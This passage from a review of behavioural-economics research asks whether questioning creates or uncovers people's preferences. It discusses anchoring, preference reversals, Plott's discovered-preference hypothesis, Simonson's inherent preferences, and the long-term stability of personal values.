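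*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, makes a stronger claim. In its three studies, some people lacked even a prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, although they had tried a sample of it. If that finding is right, a person sometimes doesn't know whether to pay for an experience or ask to be paid for it.

### When the number is plainly random

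*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that other researchers have found anchoring effects reliably in factual estimates, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, but inconsistently in preferences.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, found no anchoring effect in a large test in Amsterdam. Each of their 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between 0 and 9.90 euros, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named their lowest selling price. Those with above-median rolls asked for 6.07 euros on average, and those with below-median rolls asked for 5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average asking price among participants with the highest fifth of rolls was 1.07 times that among participants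 with the lowest fifth. For the six products in the MIT classroom, the equivalent ratios were between about 2.2 and 3.5, based on the averages in the table.

The die is the important difference because people who roll a price themselves know that it carries no information about the wine, whereas someone who writes down part of her social security number may suspect that the researchers have a reason for asking. In an earlier study by Chapman and Johnson, about a third of participants said that they had thought the number was informative. Ioannidis and colleagues then combined 19 studies with real payments. They found that the starting figure had a clear effect on valuations when it was informative or people could have taken it to be, and more so for unfamiliar goods, but they found no effect when it was plainly random. They conclude that people are too ready to treat irrelevant numbers as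 relevant, and that a random number does not automatically influence them.

This is a serious objection to the classroom result. If a student who doesn't know the price of a keyboard mistakes a number for a hint about what it costs in shops, she is wrong about the market, but her own taste in keyboards may still be definite. The objection is weaker for the sound, because nobody sells it. A hint about what other people accept shouldn't matter much to someone who has just heard the sound and knows how much she would need to be paid to hear it again. The number still influenced people's answers, which suggests they were looking for guidance. Ariely and colleagues considered that people might read the sum as a sign of some risk to their hearing, and used social security numbers in the next experiment to rule this out. Given Chapman and Johnson's result, that may not have ruled it out for everyone.

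The evidence against an effect is also limited, because only two papers in the combined analysis, the Amsterdam study and a 2012 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues, used a plainly random figure. The 2012 paper included an unfamiliar good and found no effect there either. The present evidence doesn't justify claiming that any stray number can create a valuation. It better supports the claim that people adjust their valuations to numbers that look relevant, especially for things they don't know well. That is still a problem for an elicitor, whose questions usually look relevant.

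### A range of acceptable answers

Even Ariely and colleagues think a shopper probably has a range of acceptable prices. In their example, a woman would pay some amount between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She will turn down the average wine at $40 and take it at $4, whatever numbers she has just seen. At $25, which is within her range, something else must decide her answer. If she says yes, the rare wine must also be worth more than $25 to her. Her later answers will then be consistent with each other, but a different first answer would have led to different ones.

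This is an alternative to both a precise preference and no preference at all. Our traveller might definitely be willing to pay $10 more for the direct flight and definitely be unwilling to pay $400 more, but have no definite view about amounts between $50 and $150. The $90 difference falls inside that range, so she has a gap on this question, though she still has preferences about flights. An elicitor would underestimate how much she had settled if they asked only about the $90, and would think she had settled everything if they asked only about $10 and $400.

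An imprecise preference is also different from a noisy one. Suppose the traveller sees the same two flights on the same page on two mornings and picks a different one each time. Procedure invariance has not failed, because the method of asking has not changed. She could have a definite value for the direct flight and misjudge it a little each day. Repeating the question would then average out the errors, whatever she saw first. If she has only a range of values, her answers may cluster at a point set by an early cue or by her own first answer, and repeating the question will make an arbitrary number look more reliable.

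The sound experiments fit the second account better, because people who began with different sums still differed after nine rounds. The Amsterdam results are less clear. The die had no effect, as one would expect if people had a definite value for the wine. But after people traded bottles, their selling prices moved closer together. The average distance between a person's price and the mean of their trading group fell from 2.06 euros to 1.64, which suggests that many had been unsure. They may have been unsure of their taste for the wine or of its shop price, and the trading data can't show which.

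Premise 3 therefore needs amending. A person without a settled preference may form her answer within limits that existed before anyone asked. How much asking creates depends on how wide those limits are and whether the question falls inside them.

### Two meanings of "constructed"

Researchers also disagree because they use the word "constructed" for different things. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2010), in *Values and preferences*, separate two meanings. In the first, a constructed preference is one that changes with the context. They contend that all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context affects nearly every part of judging and choosing, including people's goals at the time. In the second, a constructed preference is one that a person calculates while judging or choosing. They think that many preferences are constructed in this sense, and that it is more useful to ask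 how much calculation went into one. Their review finds that the amount depends on people's goals, their experience and the limits on their thinking.

Neither meaning is enough to show that no preference existed before the question. A preference that changes with context may be as settled as any other. A man who wants an umbrella only when it rains has a stable rule with a condition in it. The traveller may similarly prefer the direct flight when she has a talk to give and the cheaper one when she's on holiday. An observer who ignored the purpose of her trips would mistakenly record a reversal.

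Even if a person has to calculate her preference when asked, the question may not have created it, because she may be following a dependable rule. Few people know the product of 17 and 24 by heart, but anyone who works it out correctly gets 408. If a traveller always weighed money, sleep and punctuality in the same way, she would construct her preference in the sense of calculating it, but her basic values and her way of combining them would already have fixed the result. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that someone may also have a lasting disposition to like a thing before she encounters it.

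A defender of the argument must show that a person's answer depends on something she would consider irrelevant, such as whether she chooses a flight or prices it, and that neither of her conflicting answers represents her preference better than the other. The casino figures are strong evidence for the first claim. They don't settle the second, because a player who saw her choice and her prices side by side might have called one of them a mistake.

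According to Slovic, some participants in the early studies persisted in choosing one bet and pricing the other higher, and the experimenters could turn them into "money pumps". Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but values it at $2 and the $ bet at $4. The experimenter sells her the $ bet for $4, swaps it for the P bet, which she likes better, and buys that back for $2. She has lost $2 without playing either bet, and he can start again. It is hard to say that she has a single preference between the bets and just expressed it badly. But this applies only to the people who persisted. A player who corrected herself, and did so in the same direction on another day, would have given evidence of a preference that the original questions had not revealed.

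### How long a shift lasts

If asking creates preferences, it matters whether people keep them. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had students choose between two job offers. One had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but low pay and little holiday. The other paid $1,400 more and had better holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. Before seeing the offers, students rated how desirable each job feature was and how much weight they would give it. They rated the features again just after choosing, and once more later, when they heard that both companies had moved away and they would have to look for other jobs.

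Just after the choice, the ratings had shifted to support it. For example, students who took the better-paid job thought more highly of its salary and less badly of the cubicle. Among the 28 students who came back after a week, the desirability ratings had returned to about where they started. Another 82 students made two such choices and rated the features again within about 15 minutes of the first and 10 minutes of the second. By then, the shift had faded in three of the four groups of choosers. It persisted among those who took the better-paid job, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

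The weights give less evidence of a return to the starting point than the ratings of desirability do. On a scale from 0 to 8, students at first gave a weight of 5.7 to the features on which the job they later chose was worse. This weight fell to 4.6 when they chose and was still only 4.75 a week later. With so few students, the last figure may not mean much, but it doesn't support a full return.

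Simon and colleagues also found that students mostly chose in line with their earlier ratings. Making the decision amplified the preferences they already had. This counts against the claim that asking creates preferences out of nothing, because the students had preferences beforehand and mostly returned to them afterwards. It supports the more modest claim that deciding made a slight preference look strong. An agent who interviews someone just after she has chosen the job with the private office may record her enthusiasm for the office and plan around it, even though fifteen minutes later she might care about it no more than she did before.

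The sound experiments seem to conflict with this, since the effect of the first sum persisted through all the rounds. People who had named a price may have remembered it and tried to stay consistent, while the students had no number to defend and thought the original jobs were gone. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to people, or when people keep revisiting a decision, such as a driver who regrets her choice of car every time she fills the tank. They did not test choices with material consequences. They also asked about a cubicle in general before and after the choice, but about "a cubicle at Bonnie's Best" at the moment of choice, when some students may have been rating the whole job.

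### Archaeologists and architects

People who elicit values for a living have to decide how to respond to this argument. When Gregory and colleagues urged survey designers to work as architects and not as archaeologists, they were writing about surveys that ask what people would pay for an environmental good in an imaginary market. The answers could affect how much a polluter owed, because in 1989 an American appeals court had given stated values equal standing with values inferred from behaviour in assessing damage to natural resources.

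A researcher who elicits values the way an archaeologist digs tries to uncover a value people already had. She keeps her questions neutral so as not to disturb that value, and judges the result by whether it matches. Most environmental goods have no market price to check the result against. Researchers can compare different valuation methods, and Gregory and colleagues report that these agree to within about 50 percent either way. But the amount people would pay to gain a good is often far below the amount they would accept to lose it, and their answers also reverse when they price options instead of choosing between them. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 41 percent of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer and then put a higher cash value on the computer. A researcher who assumes they already had a settled preference would have to say which answer reflected it.

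An architect has no earlier building to match, so others judge her work by her process and by whether the building will stand. Gregory and colleagues therefore propose criteria for the process. A good method should include the many kinds of value people see in a wetland or a forest, keep refusals low, and exclude irrelevant considerations. They suspect, for example, that people would ask for more compensation for a habitat damaged by a spill from a chemical company they detested than for one damaged by natural causes. Blame may matter a great deal to respondents, but it is legally irrelevant to the habitat's value.

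The contrast between uncovering values and constructing them is less absolute than the architect metaphor suggests. Gregory and colleagues deny only that people hold their environmental values in monetary form, so an analyst still has to find out what people care about before helping them construct a value. Otherwise the value may be consistent and well documented but have little to do with them.

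It's also unclear how much a defensible process guarantees. Two competent teams could meet every criterion and get different values for the same wetland. If teams working separately usually got similar results, that would suggest that people's basic values leave little room for construction, and someone who compares questioning to archaeology might reasonably say that the value was there to find. If their results differed widely, a court would have to decide which to use, and it couldn't do so from the respondents' values alone.

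Slovic describes a similar difficulty in medicine, which the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised in a paper on informed consent. Under shared decision-making, the doctor explains the options and the patient takes primary responsibility for choosing. This assumes the patient has preferences to apply to the information. If the doctor helps create those preferences by how she presents an operation, she can't pass all the responsibility to the patient just by informing him. MacLean has no simple rule, but thinks she needs a longer and more interactive conversation than usual, staying aware of her influence and taking care not to dominate.

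## The argument that asking uncovers the preference

A doctor who fears shaping her patient's wishes has an easier task if he already has a preference about the operation but hasn't found it yet. She can give him time and information, and wait for his answers to settle. The economist Charles Plott argued that people discover stable preferences in this way, through practice. Itamar Simonson argued that people have lasting dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never encountered. Both accept that answers change with how the question is asked, but deny that this shows people have no preferences.

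### Discovery through practice

Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) opens by contrasting economics with psychology. Economists mostly study choices in markets, committees and other organised settings, and seldom ask what people are thinking. Psychologists study thought without any particular setting in mind. The difference matters for Plott's hypothesis because people can try again in a market but usually answer a questionnaire only once.

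According to the discovered preference hypothesis, a person's preferences are coherent from the start, but her decisions may not reveal them. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, explains that biases can affect what she does when she first faces an unfamiliar task. As she gains experience, with enough at stake to make the effort worthwhile, she eventually arrives at what Plott calls "considered choices", which reflect her stable underlying preferences. Plott therefore leaves psychologists to explain departures from the tendencies that rational-choice models predict.

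A player at the Four Queens who chose the P bet and put a higher price on the $ bet would be at the start of this process. If she kept buying and selling bets with her own money, Plott would expect her reversals to become rarer. He would also expect her to end up with her own ranking of the bets, whatever prices she first named. The second prediction is harder to meet, because people can also become consistent by sticking to an arbitrary first answer.

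Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, turn the hypothesis into a mathematical model. Their consumer, Alice, gets utility u(x | B) from a bundle of goods x, where B stands for her true tastes and never changes. At time t she believes that her tastes are Bᵗ, so she buys the bundle x* that maximises u(x | Bᵗ) within her budget. Her loss from not knowing her own tastes is

Δuᵗ = max u(x | B) − u(x* | B),

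where the maximum is over the bundles she could have afforded. She notices when a bundle turns out better or worse than she expected. Once she has consumed a good often enough to work out her true taste for it, she corrects her belief.

Alice eventually learns her taste for every good she didn't initially expect to dislike. But she never buys a good she expects to dislike, so if she is wrong about it, she stays wrong. One of the three economists had assumed that she herself wouldn't like celeriac, and thinks she might never have learned that she did if nobody had induced her to try it. If W⁰ is the set of goods Alice expects to dislike at the start, and W is the set she would actually dislike, her losses are sure to end eventually only if W⁰ ⊆ W, meaning that all her initial aversions are correct.

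Alice's choices can become completely stable without matching her true tastes. If an elicitor found that the traveller firmly opposed early flights however he asked, he would have good evidence that her preference was settled, but he would not know whether she had ever taken an early flight.

Delaney and colleagues expect choices to be least stable among people who are young, poor or forgetful, and for goods that are rare, expensive or different each time. Someone may buy too few houses in a lifetime to learn what she likes in a house. The model also predicts that more experienced people are less likely to choose a new experience voluntarily but more likely to be pleasantly surprised by one, because they have already tried what they expected to like but not what they expected to dislike. A later version of *Preference Discovery* reports an online experiment in which people learned as the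 model predicts, with the expected biases, but made even more errors than it implies.

### Learning the task or learning one's taste

Better answers after practice do not by themselves show that anyone has discovered a preference. Delaney and colleagues report that Jacinto Braga and Chris Starmer distinguished in 2005 between "institutional learning", which is about objective circumstances such as the rules of an auction, and "value learning", which is about one's own tastes. Someone who bids for a bottle of wine in ten auctions may learn that she gains nothing by bidding less than the wine is worth to her. She may also learn how much she likes the wine. Either kind of learning could make her bids steadier.

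The distinction suggests a test of Plott's hypothesis. An experimenter can remove any question of taste by promising to buy a token back for, say, $5. Participants don't have to discover how much they like $5, so if their bids for the token get closer to that amount, they must be learning the procedure. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which bids did converge on such a fixed value. Once participants have mastered the procedure, the experimenter can replace the token with wine and let only half of them taste it between rounds. If the tasters' bids become steadier and the others' don't, the tasters have learned something about their response to the wine.

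The Allais paradox is a pattern of choices between gambles that violates expected utility theory, the theory that people value a gamble by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Van de Kuilen and Wakker found that repeating the choices reduced these violations only when people received feedback. Delaney and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence of discovery. But the result is consistent with people learning either their own attitude to risk or what a one-in-ten chance feels like as they watch gambles being played out.

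Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) describe the argument that market discipline encourages people to correct their behaviour, and so helps reveal their underlying preferences more accurately. But a market also shows everyone the same prices. A trader who isn't sure what a bottle is worth to her may move towards the going price, and her answers will become more orderly without reflecting her own preferences any better.

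Plott's hypothesis is also hard to refute. *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 2001) points out that it appears to protect expected utility theory from unfavourable experiments, because a defender can always reply that the participants had too little opportunity or incentive to discover what they wanted. The paper therefore works out what distortions an experiment should contain if Plott is right, and how to control for them. Sugden reports that, in tests he ran with several colleagues, violations of expected utility theory often persisted after repeated experience with real incentives, sometimes in markets. Plott's defenders can ask for still more practice, but unless they say in advance how much is enough, no result could count against the hypothesis.

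### Simonson's pillow

Simonson's 2008 argument doesn't depend on practice. He was already satisfied with how he slept when he tried a new pillow, and he liked it immediately. He offers this as a sign of a dormant preference that did not come from the context. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) quote his definition of inherent preferences as stable components or dispositions that reside in a person over a long period, even before they have been tested.

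Such a disposition can concern something that doesn't exist yet. The Nintendo Wii is a games console with a remote control that responds to the player's movements. Before it existed, a person could already have been the kind of player who would enjoy it. She had no ranking of the Wii against other consoles, so she had no settled preference. But an observer who knew enough about her might have predicted her reaction. Simonson thinks such dispositions have most influence when people experience an object, and less when they compare descriptions and have an obvious reference point.

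He also thinks that researchers have overstated the case for construction. In his view, much of their evidence reflects the fact that people struggle to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Some of the best-known demonstrations used unusual tasks and may have benefited from the effects they were meant to show. Kivetz and colleagues say that researchers have often demonstrated construction by carefully engineering the setting and the options.

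Few people have to trade an unpleasant noise against a drink of Gatorade and vinegar, which limits what such experiments can show about how often people construct their preferences in ordinary shopping. The unfamiliarity of the choice is less damaging to the claim that people construct preferences when they lack a ready answer, because testing that claim requires a question they haven't already answered. Some important questions outside the laboratory are just as unusual, such as what a wetland is worth or whether to have an operation. Simonson's criticism is stronger against the broad conclusion that all preferences are constructed, which experiments on unfamiliar choices can't support.

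### Whether the notion is clear

Bettman, Luce and Payne replied the same year with *Preference construction and preference stability: Putting the pillow to rest* (2008). They argue that researchers on construction had already acknowledged and studied stability. They had written in 1998, for example, that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects. In their view, stable preferences are compatible with construction, and Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear. They would rather study the conditions that lead to stable preferences.

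Construction can easily produce stable answers. If our traveller works out her choice from scratch every month, but the prices, the timetable and the page never change, her bookings will look exactly like those of someone who retrieves a stored preference. Kivetz and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to Simonson, concede that a preference may look stable because people repeatedly construct it in the same context.

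The charge of unclarity is also hard to answer with the pillow example alone. If the only evidence for Simonson's dormant preference is that he liked the pillow, then attributing the preference to him only restates that he liked it. Someone could invent a dormant preference after any purchase. Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently hard to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent preference, and ask whether something in the shop might have attracted Simonson without his noticing. They also suggest that he may have learned his taste by sleeping on the pillow, which would make his example closer to one of Plott's.

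*Preference construction and preference stability* raises a further problem for both Plott and Simonson. Construction can influence how much people enjoy an experience, as well as their predictions about it. If a shop assistant describes the pillow as the one good hotels use, Simonson may sleep better on it. The description would then have affected his experience, so the experience isn't an independent check on what he wanted beforehand.

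### Dispositions in a context

Kivetz and colleagues try to combine the two views by making the underlying preferences less specific. In their account, people have dispositions towards "meta-attributes" such as comfort, speed or pleasure, and these become preferences for particular products when people encounter the products. A video game player may be disposed to enjoy lifelike games without having any preference about motion-sensitive remotes. A child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet foods, and this becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli once she tastes both. The dispositions may come from genes, childhood, needs or personal values, and people needn't be aware of them. They resemble Fischhoff's basic values, except that people can usually state their basic values.

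A disposition can also determine the direction of a preference but not its strength. Someone may always want a faster computer, but how much she cares about an extra processor core may depend on which models the shop has.

Kivetz and colleagues point out that some of the standard evidence for construction depends on people having such ordered preferences. Suppose the booking site adds a second connecting flight, identical to the $220 one except that it costs $240. Nobody should choose it, but its presence can make the $220 flight more attractive. This decoy effect can change which flight a traveller chooses, but it works only if she already preferred paying less for the same flight before she opened the page. Otherwise, the $220 flight wouldn't look better beside the decoy.

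To represent both influences, Kivetz and colleagues use an equation that Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S).

Here V is the value a person acts on when she considers option x among the set of options S, v is the part that doesn't depend on the other options, g is the part that does, and θ is the weight of the context. If θ is zero, she is the economist's standard consumer, and if θ is large, her choices depend heavily on the other options presented.

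The equation also shows why it is hard to find out how much of a preference is inherent. Suppose an analyst could measure V on two versions of the booking page, S₁ and S₂. The difference is

V(x, S₁) − V(x, S₂) = θ[g(x, S₁) − g(x, S₂)].

The v terms cancel, so comparing pages shows what the context contributed to the difference. To measure v this way, the analyst would need a page with no context, but people always choose flights in some context. He can assume that one page is neutral, or that the effects of many pages average out to zero, but his estimate of the inherent part will depend on that assumption. Kivetz and colleagues similarly warn that even if a model of this kind fits people's choices better than its rivals, that doesn't show that it describes how they form preferences.

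They add that v itself can change slowly as people learn, tire of things or develop new tastes, and that a passing context can affect how it develops. A traveller who once takes the early flight because it was at the top of the page may come to like arriving with a free afternoon. The page helped form her preference, though a year later that preference is as firm as any other.

### Recognising an objective

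A person can also discover, or seem to discover, that she wants something when she sees it written down. This is what happened in the studies by Bond and colleagues, whose participants left out about half of the objectives they later recognised as theirs. In each study, business students first listed everything that mattered to them in an important decision. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list that the researchers had compiled, and noted which ticks matched something they had written themselves. The others were "recognised" objectives. The averages were as follows:

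| Decision | Items on master list | Items ticked | On student's own list | Recognised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme (62 full-time students) | 28 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme (70 executive students) | 31 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship (28 students) | 29 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The internship students were making their decision at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives and received a reminder halfway through, so haste is unlikely to explain the omissions. The missing objectives also mattered to the students. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives about a week after seeing the master list, and 35 percent of those who had done the exercise had failed to list their top one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave recognised objectives an average importance of 6.8, and those they had listed themselves 7.4.

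Bond and colleagues conclude that people view decisions too narrowly and so fail to think of things that matter to them. They assume that a student who ticks an item already cared about it. But if our traveller says yes when the clerk asks whether legroom matters, she may have cared about it for years and forgotten to mention it. She may never have considered it, but infer that it matters because she generally likes comfort. Or she may accept the suggestion because it sounds like something a sensible traveller would want. The clerk hears the same "yes" in each case, but she has recognised a value, in the ordinary sense of "recognised", only if she already cared about legroom.

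The researchers have some replies to the charge of suggestion. The students were anonymous, so they had little reason to tick items just to look thorough, and they probably would not have gone on to rate such items as important. The internship students also gave a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", an average rating of only 2.9, so they were not endorsing everything they saw. However, that objective appeared only at the rating stage, not on the master list, and interns seldom expect to mentor anyone. A stronger test would put some attractive but invented objectives on the list and see how many students claimed them.

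Another comparison in the study is less informative than it looks. Participants rated recognised objectives about two points higher than a baseline item about communication skills. But they had selected every recognised objective themselves, while only five had ticked the baseline item, so most of the people rating it had already passed over it.

The length of the list may matter too. In all three studies, students ticked about half of the items. If a list of sixty items produced thirty ticks, people would seem to have missed a much larger share of their objectives, even though the lists they wrote themselves were the same. A longer list might remind them of more real objectives, but these should eventually run out, and the extra ticks should then go to items of little importance.

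One of the researchers, Ralph Keeney, had seen a similar pattern outside the classroom. In the mid-1990s he interviewed twelve executives, including the chairman of the parent company, about the objectives of the new firm Seagate Software. On average, each mentioned 14 of the 39 specific objectives on the combined list, though they had an hour each, prompts from the interviewer and a chance to amend their answers. The managers then agreed that the full list represented the firm's aims. But group agreement is weak evidence of what each member had wanted beforehand. One executive later wrote that the exercise had helped to integrate the organisation, which we would also expect if the exercise had created some of the common purpose that the list described.

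Past behaviour would be better evidence than agreement with a suggested objective. A student seeking an internship might tick "is in a specific location" after leaving it off her own list. If she had already applied mainly to firms near her family, the objective was probably guiding her before she saw it suggested. If her applications were scattered across the country, she may have adopted the objective from the suggestions, or at least never acted on it. Even then, an analyst couldn't just ignore the tick and trust her own list, because so many people left their most important objective off their own lists.

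### The consistent agent inside

The discovered preference hypothesis assumes that a coherent set of preferences lies beneath people's conflicting choices. Kahneman attacked this assumption in a 1996 comment on Plott, which Sugden quotes at length. Plott's approach treats rational behavior as needing no further explanation. When people behave irrationally, it treats their rationality as latent and looks for what interfered. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained only illusions. For example, people overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur as a cue to distance. The same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day, so it is needed to explain accurate vision as much as the illusion.

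In 2016, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden raised a related objection to work in welfare economics that uses psychology to judge what would make people better off. In Sugden's summary, economists in this field simply assume that people have coherent latent preferences, and then judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. They treat an inconsistent person as if a consistent agent inside her were trying to express its wishes but her errors got in the way.

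Suppose a woman takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake first and fruit when it puts fruit first. A planner who says she really wants fruit is treating one choice as authentic and the other as a mistake. Her choices don't justify this, because they are equally good evidence that she really wants cake. Unless he has other evidence about her, he may only be expressing his own view of cake. This objection applies to libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's proposal to arrange choices so that people tend to pick what they would truly prefer, while leaving the other options open.

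Sugden sent the paper to Kahneman in 2015, expecting him to agree, and prints their correspondence. Kahneman thought that people often know which of their conflicting answers to trust. They may feel that their "true self" speaks when they are calm, have time to reflect, or see the question in a broad frame. As evidence, he offered an informal observation about a theatregoer who loses either her ticket or the same amount in cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People often changed their answer from not buying to buying when they were asked about the lost ticket first and the lost money second. When the order was reversed, they said they would buy a ticket and kept to that answer.

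So people tended to end up willing to buy a ticket, whichever question came first. This is more than the casino reversals showed, and it gives Kahneman a reason to trust one answer over the other that doesn't depend on the planner's opinion, though the observation is informal. People might also have changed their minds because they found the broader question a better argument for buying. In that case, questioning would have constructed their preference, even though the result was predictable.

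Kahneman didn't think every conflict could be resolved this way. In a problem about an epidemic, people choose differently depending on whether the programmes to fight it are described by lives saved or lives lost. People were "dumbfounded" when he and Tversky confronted them with their conflicting choices, and neither answer seemed more truly theirs. He accepted that people have no true preference on such a question.

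Sugden replies that if people have stable, predictable judgements about which context best expresses their true selves, they do have latent preferences on that question, but whether they have such judgements is an empirical matter. He doubts that people think in terms of a true self as often as Kahneman supposes, or that they always identify it with their calm self. For example, a woman planning her diet on Monday may feel that eating cake on Sunday did not reflect who she really is, then feel the same way about the diet at a party the following weekend.

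People may still have underlying preferences if the objection is right, but anyone who wants to correct a person's choices on her behalf must produce evidence of her preference on the specific question. Kahneman largely accepts this burden of proof, since he would let each person identify the context in which she trusts herself.

### Telling discovery from construction

The order of the theatre questions suggests what to look for. An experimenter can start people from different cues, give them the same experience, and see whether their answers converge. Let A(s, t) be the average answer, after t rounds, of a group that began with cue s. If people are discovering preferences, then for two groups that began with different cues s and s′,

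A(s, t) − A(s′, t) → 0 as t increases.

If people have fixed on an arbitrary starting point, each person's answers may become consistent, but the difference between the groups will remain.

Researchers have built this idea into contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask what people would pay for a good. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues extended the method to test whether people already have values or learn them through repetition and experience. Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues, in *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation*, distinguish four kinds of values: those well formed from the start, those discovered through repetition, those that are consistent but shaped by the preceding price, and those that are inconsistent. A single question can't show which kind a person holds, because each can produce a plausible figure.

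By this standard, the experiments with sounds count against discovery, since the groups still differed after nine rounds. The Amsterdam wine traders are harder to interpret. Their prices moved closer together, but people who discover their own tastes should still differ, because some like the wine more than others. It would be better evidence of discovery if the starting cue stopped affecting prices while the differences between individuals remained. To test for this, the experimenter would have to keep each person's experience private, so that nobody could copy a market price.

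He would also have to assign the experiences rather than let people choose them. Otherwise, those who start with a low opinion of celeriac won't eat any, and the groups will continue to differ even if everyone has a definite taste they haven't yet discovered.

Convergence could still mislead, because experience can create a taste as well as reveal one. If two groups eat celeriac every day for a month and both end up liking it, they may simply have got used to it. The experimenter needs to predict their tastes beforehand, and Kivetz and colleagues recommend looking for ways to detect dispositions before people encounter the object. For Simonson's pillow, a researcher might record how people sleep and what they find comfortable, predict which pillow each will prefer after a month, and then randomly vary the shop and the sales talk. If the early measurements predicted people's eventual choices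 in every shop, something in the sleepers was already guiding those choices. It could be a dormant preference or a liking for comfort that they applied reliably, and the experiment wouldn't distinguish between the two.

A doctor can ask a patient about an operation in different ways and on different days, and describe the results both as survival rates and as death rates. If his answers agree, she has some evidence of a settled preference, though he has never experienced what he is choosing and can't have the operation several times to see whether his answers converge.

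## How stable values and opinions are over time

Researchers have asked thousands of people the same questions more than once, in some studies over decades. The results help test a compromise between discovery and construction, in which people have settled basic values, such as thrift or a concern for health, but construct their answers to specific questions. If the compromise is right, people should give steady answers about what matters to them in general and unsteady ones about particular policies, gambles or products.

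### What a retest correlation measures

Test–retest stability is how closely people's answers agree when they face the same question again later. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and about 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. For measures of risk preference, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 7 to 14 days as the usual interval and 0.8 as a benchmark for good reliability.

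The correlation between people's answers at two different times can be well below 0.8 even if nobody has changed her mind. Suppose four travellers have fixed views on how much punctuality matters, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each reports her view with some error, because she clicks carelessly or has just missed a train.

| Traveller | True view | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 10 |
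| B | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 100 | 90 |

The two sets of answers correlate at only 0.53, although nobody's view moved.

More generally, let each answer be a true view T plus an error e. The reliability of the question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true views:

ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)).

If the errors are unrelated to the true views and to each other, and the question is equally reliable both times, then

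r = ρ × s,

where s is the correlation between people's true views on the two occasions. A single retest gives r but neither ρ nor s. A correlation of 0.5 could come from a perfect question and changing views, or from a noisy question and views that never change.

Retesting people at several intervals helps to separate error from real change. Error lowers the correlation between tests as much after a week as after ten years, while real change usually builds up. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* reports retests on ten life values within minutes, when people's values had presumably stayed the same. People answered more consistently with best–worst scaling than with ranking. In best–worst scaling, they pick the most and least important items from a set. Some of the instability in people's answers therefore comes from the form of the question.

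### Basic values over twelve and eighteen years

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised the most widely used scheme of basic values. It arranges ten types of value, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction, in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict, so a person who cares a lot about security will usually care less about stimulation.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven rounds of questions between 2008 and 2020. Across nine of Schwartz's values, people's answers correlated at 0.53 on average between neighbouring rounds, and at 0.44 over the full twelve years. The length of the gap between neighbouring rounds hardly mattered, as the average was 0.53 for both the one-year gap from 2008 to 2009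 and the three-year gap from 2017 to 2020.

So most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation had already appeared after one year, as we would expect if the questions were noisy and the values changed slowly. If all of that one-year shortfall is measurement error, the true values correlated at about 0.83 (0.44/0.53) over twelve years. This is an upper estimate, because some people's values may have changed between neighbouring rounds.

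Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with the same person's ranking in 2020. The two rankings correlated at 0.61 on average, ranging from 0.48 among Millennials, the youngest group, to 0.64 among Baby-boomers. Part of this correlation reflects priorities that respondents shared, since benevolence was the most important value overall and stimulation came near the bottom. Two strangers' rankings would therefore also correlate to some extent, and only the correlation above that level would reflect a person's stability.

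*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) argues that values continue to develop in adults. One of its two German panels followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when their average age was 28, to 2017. The researchers asked them about ten Schwartz items every three and a half years and grouped the items into four broader values. Correlations between consecutive rounds ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Over the eighteen years, a little more than half of the variation was between people, and the rest was within the same person over time.

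Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute the variation within people to change, but differences in people's long-term trends explained only about 3 to 6 percent of the variance. Someone who rates tradition at 5, then 3, then 5 again adds to that variation without showing a long-term trend, and may only have answered carelessly in the middle round. Each broader value was measured with two or three items, so the scores were probably noisy. Still, some averages did change. Conservation, which covers social order, politeness and respect for tradition, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. The other panel, which represented the German population but was asked different questions, also showed change up to age 40.

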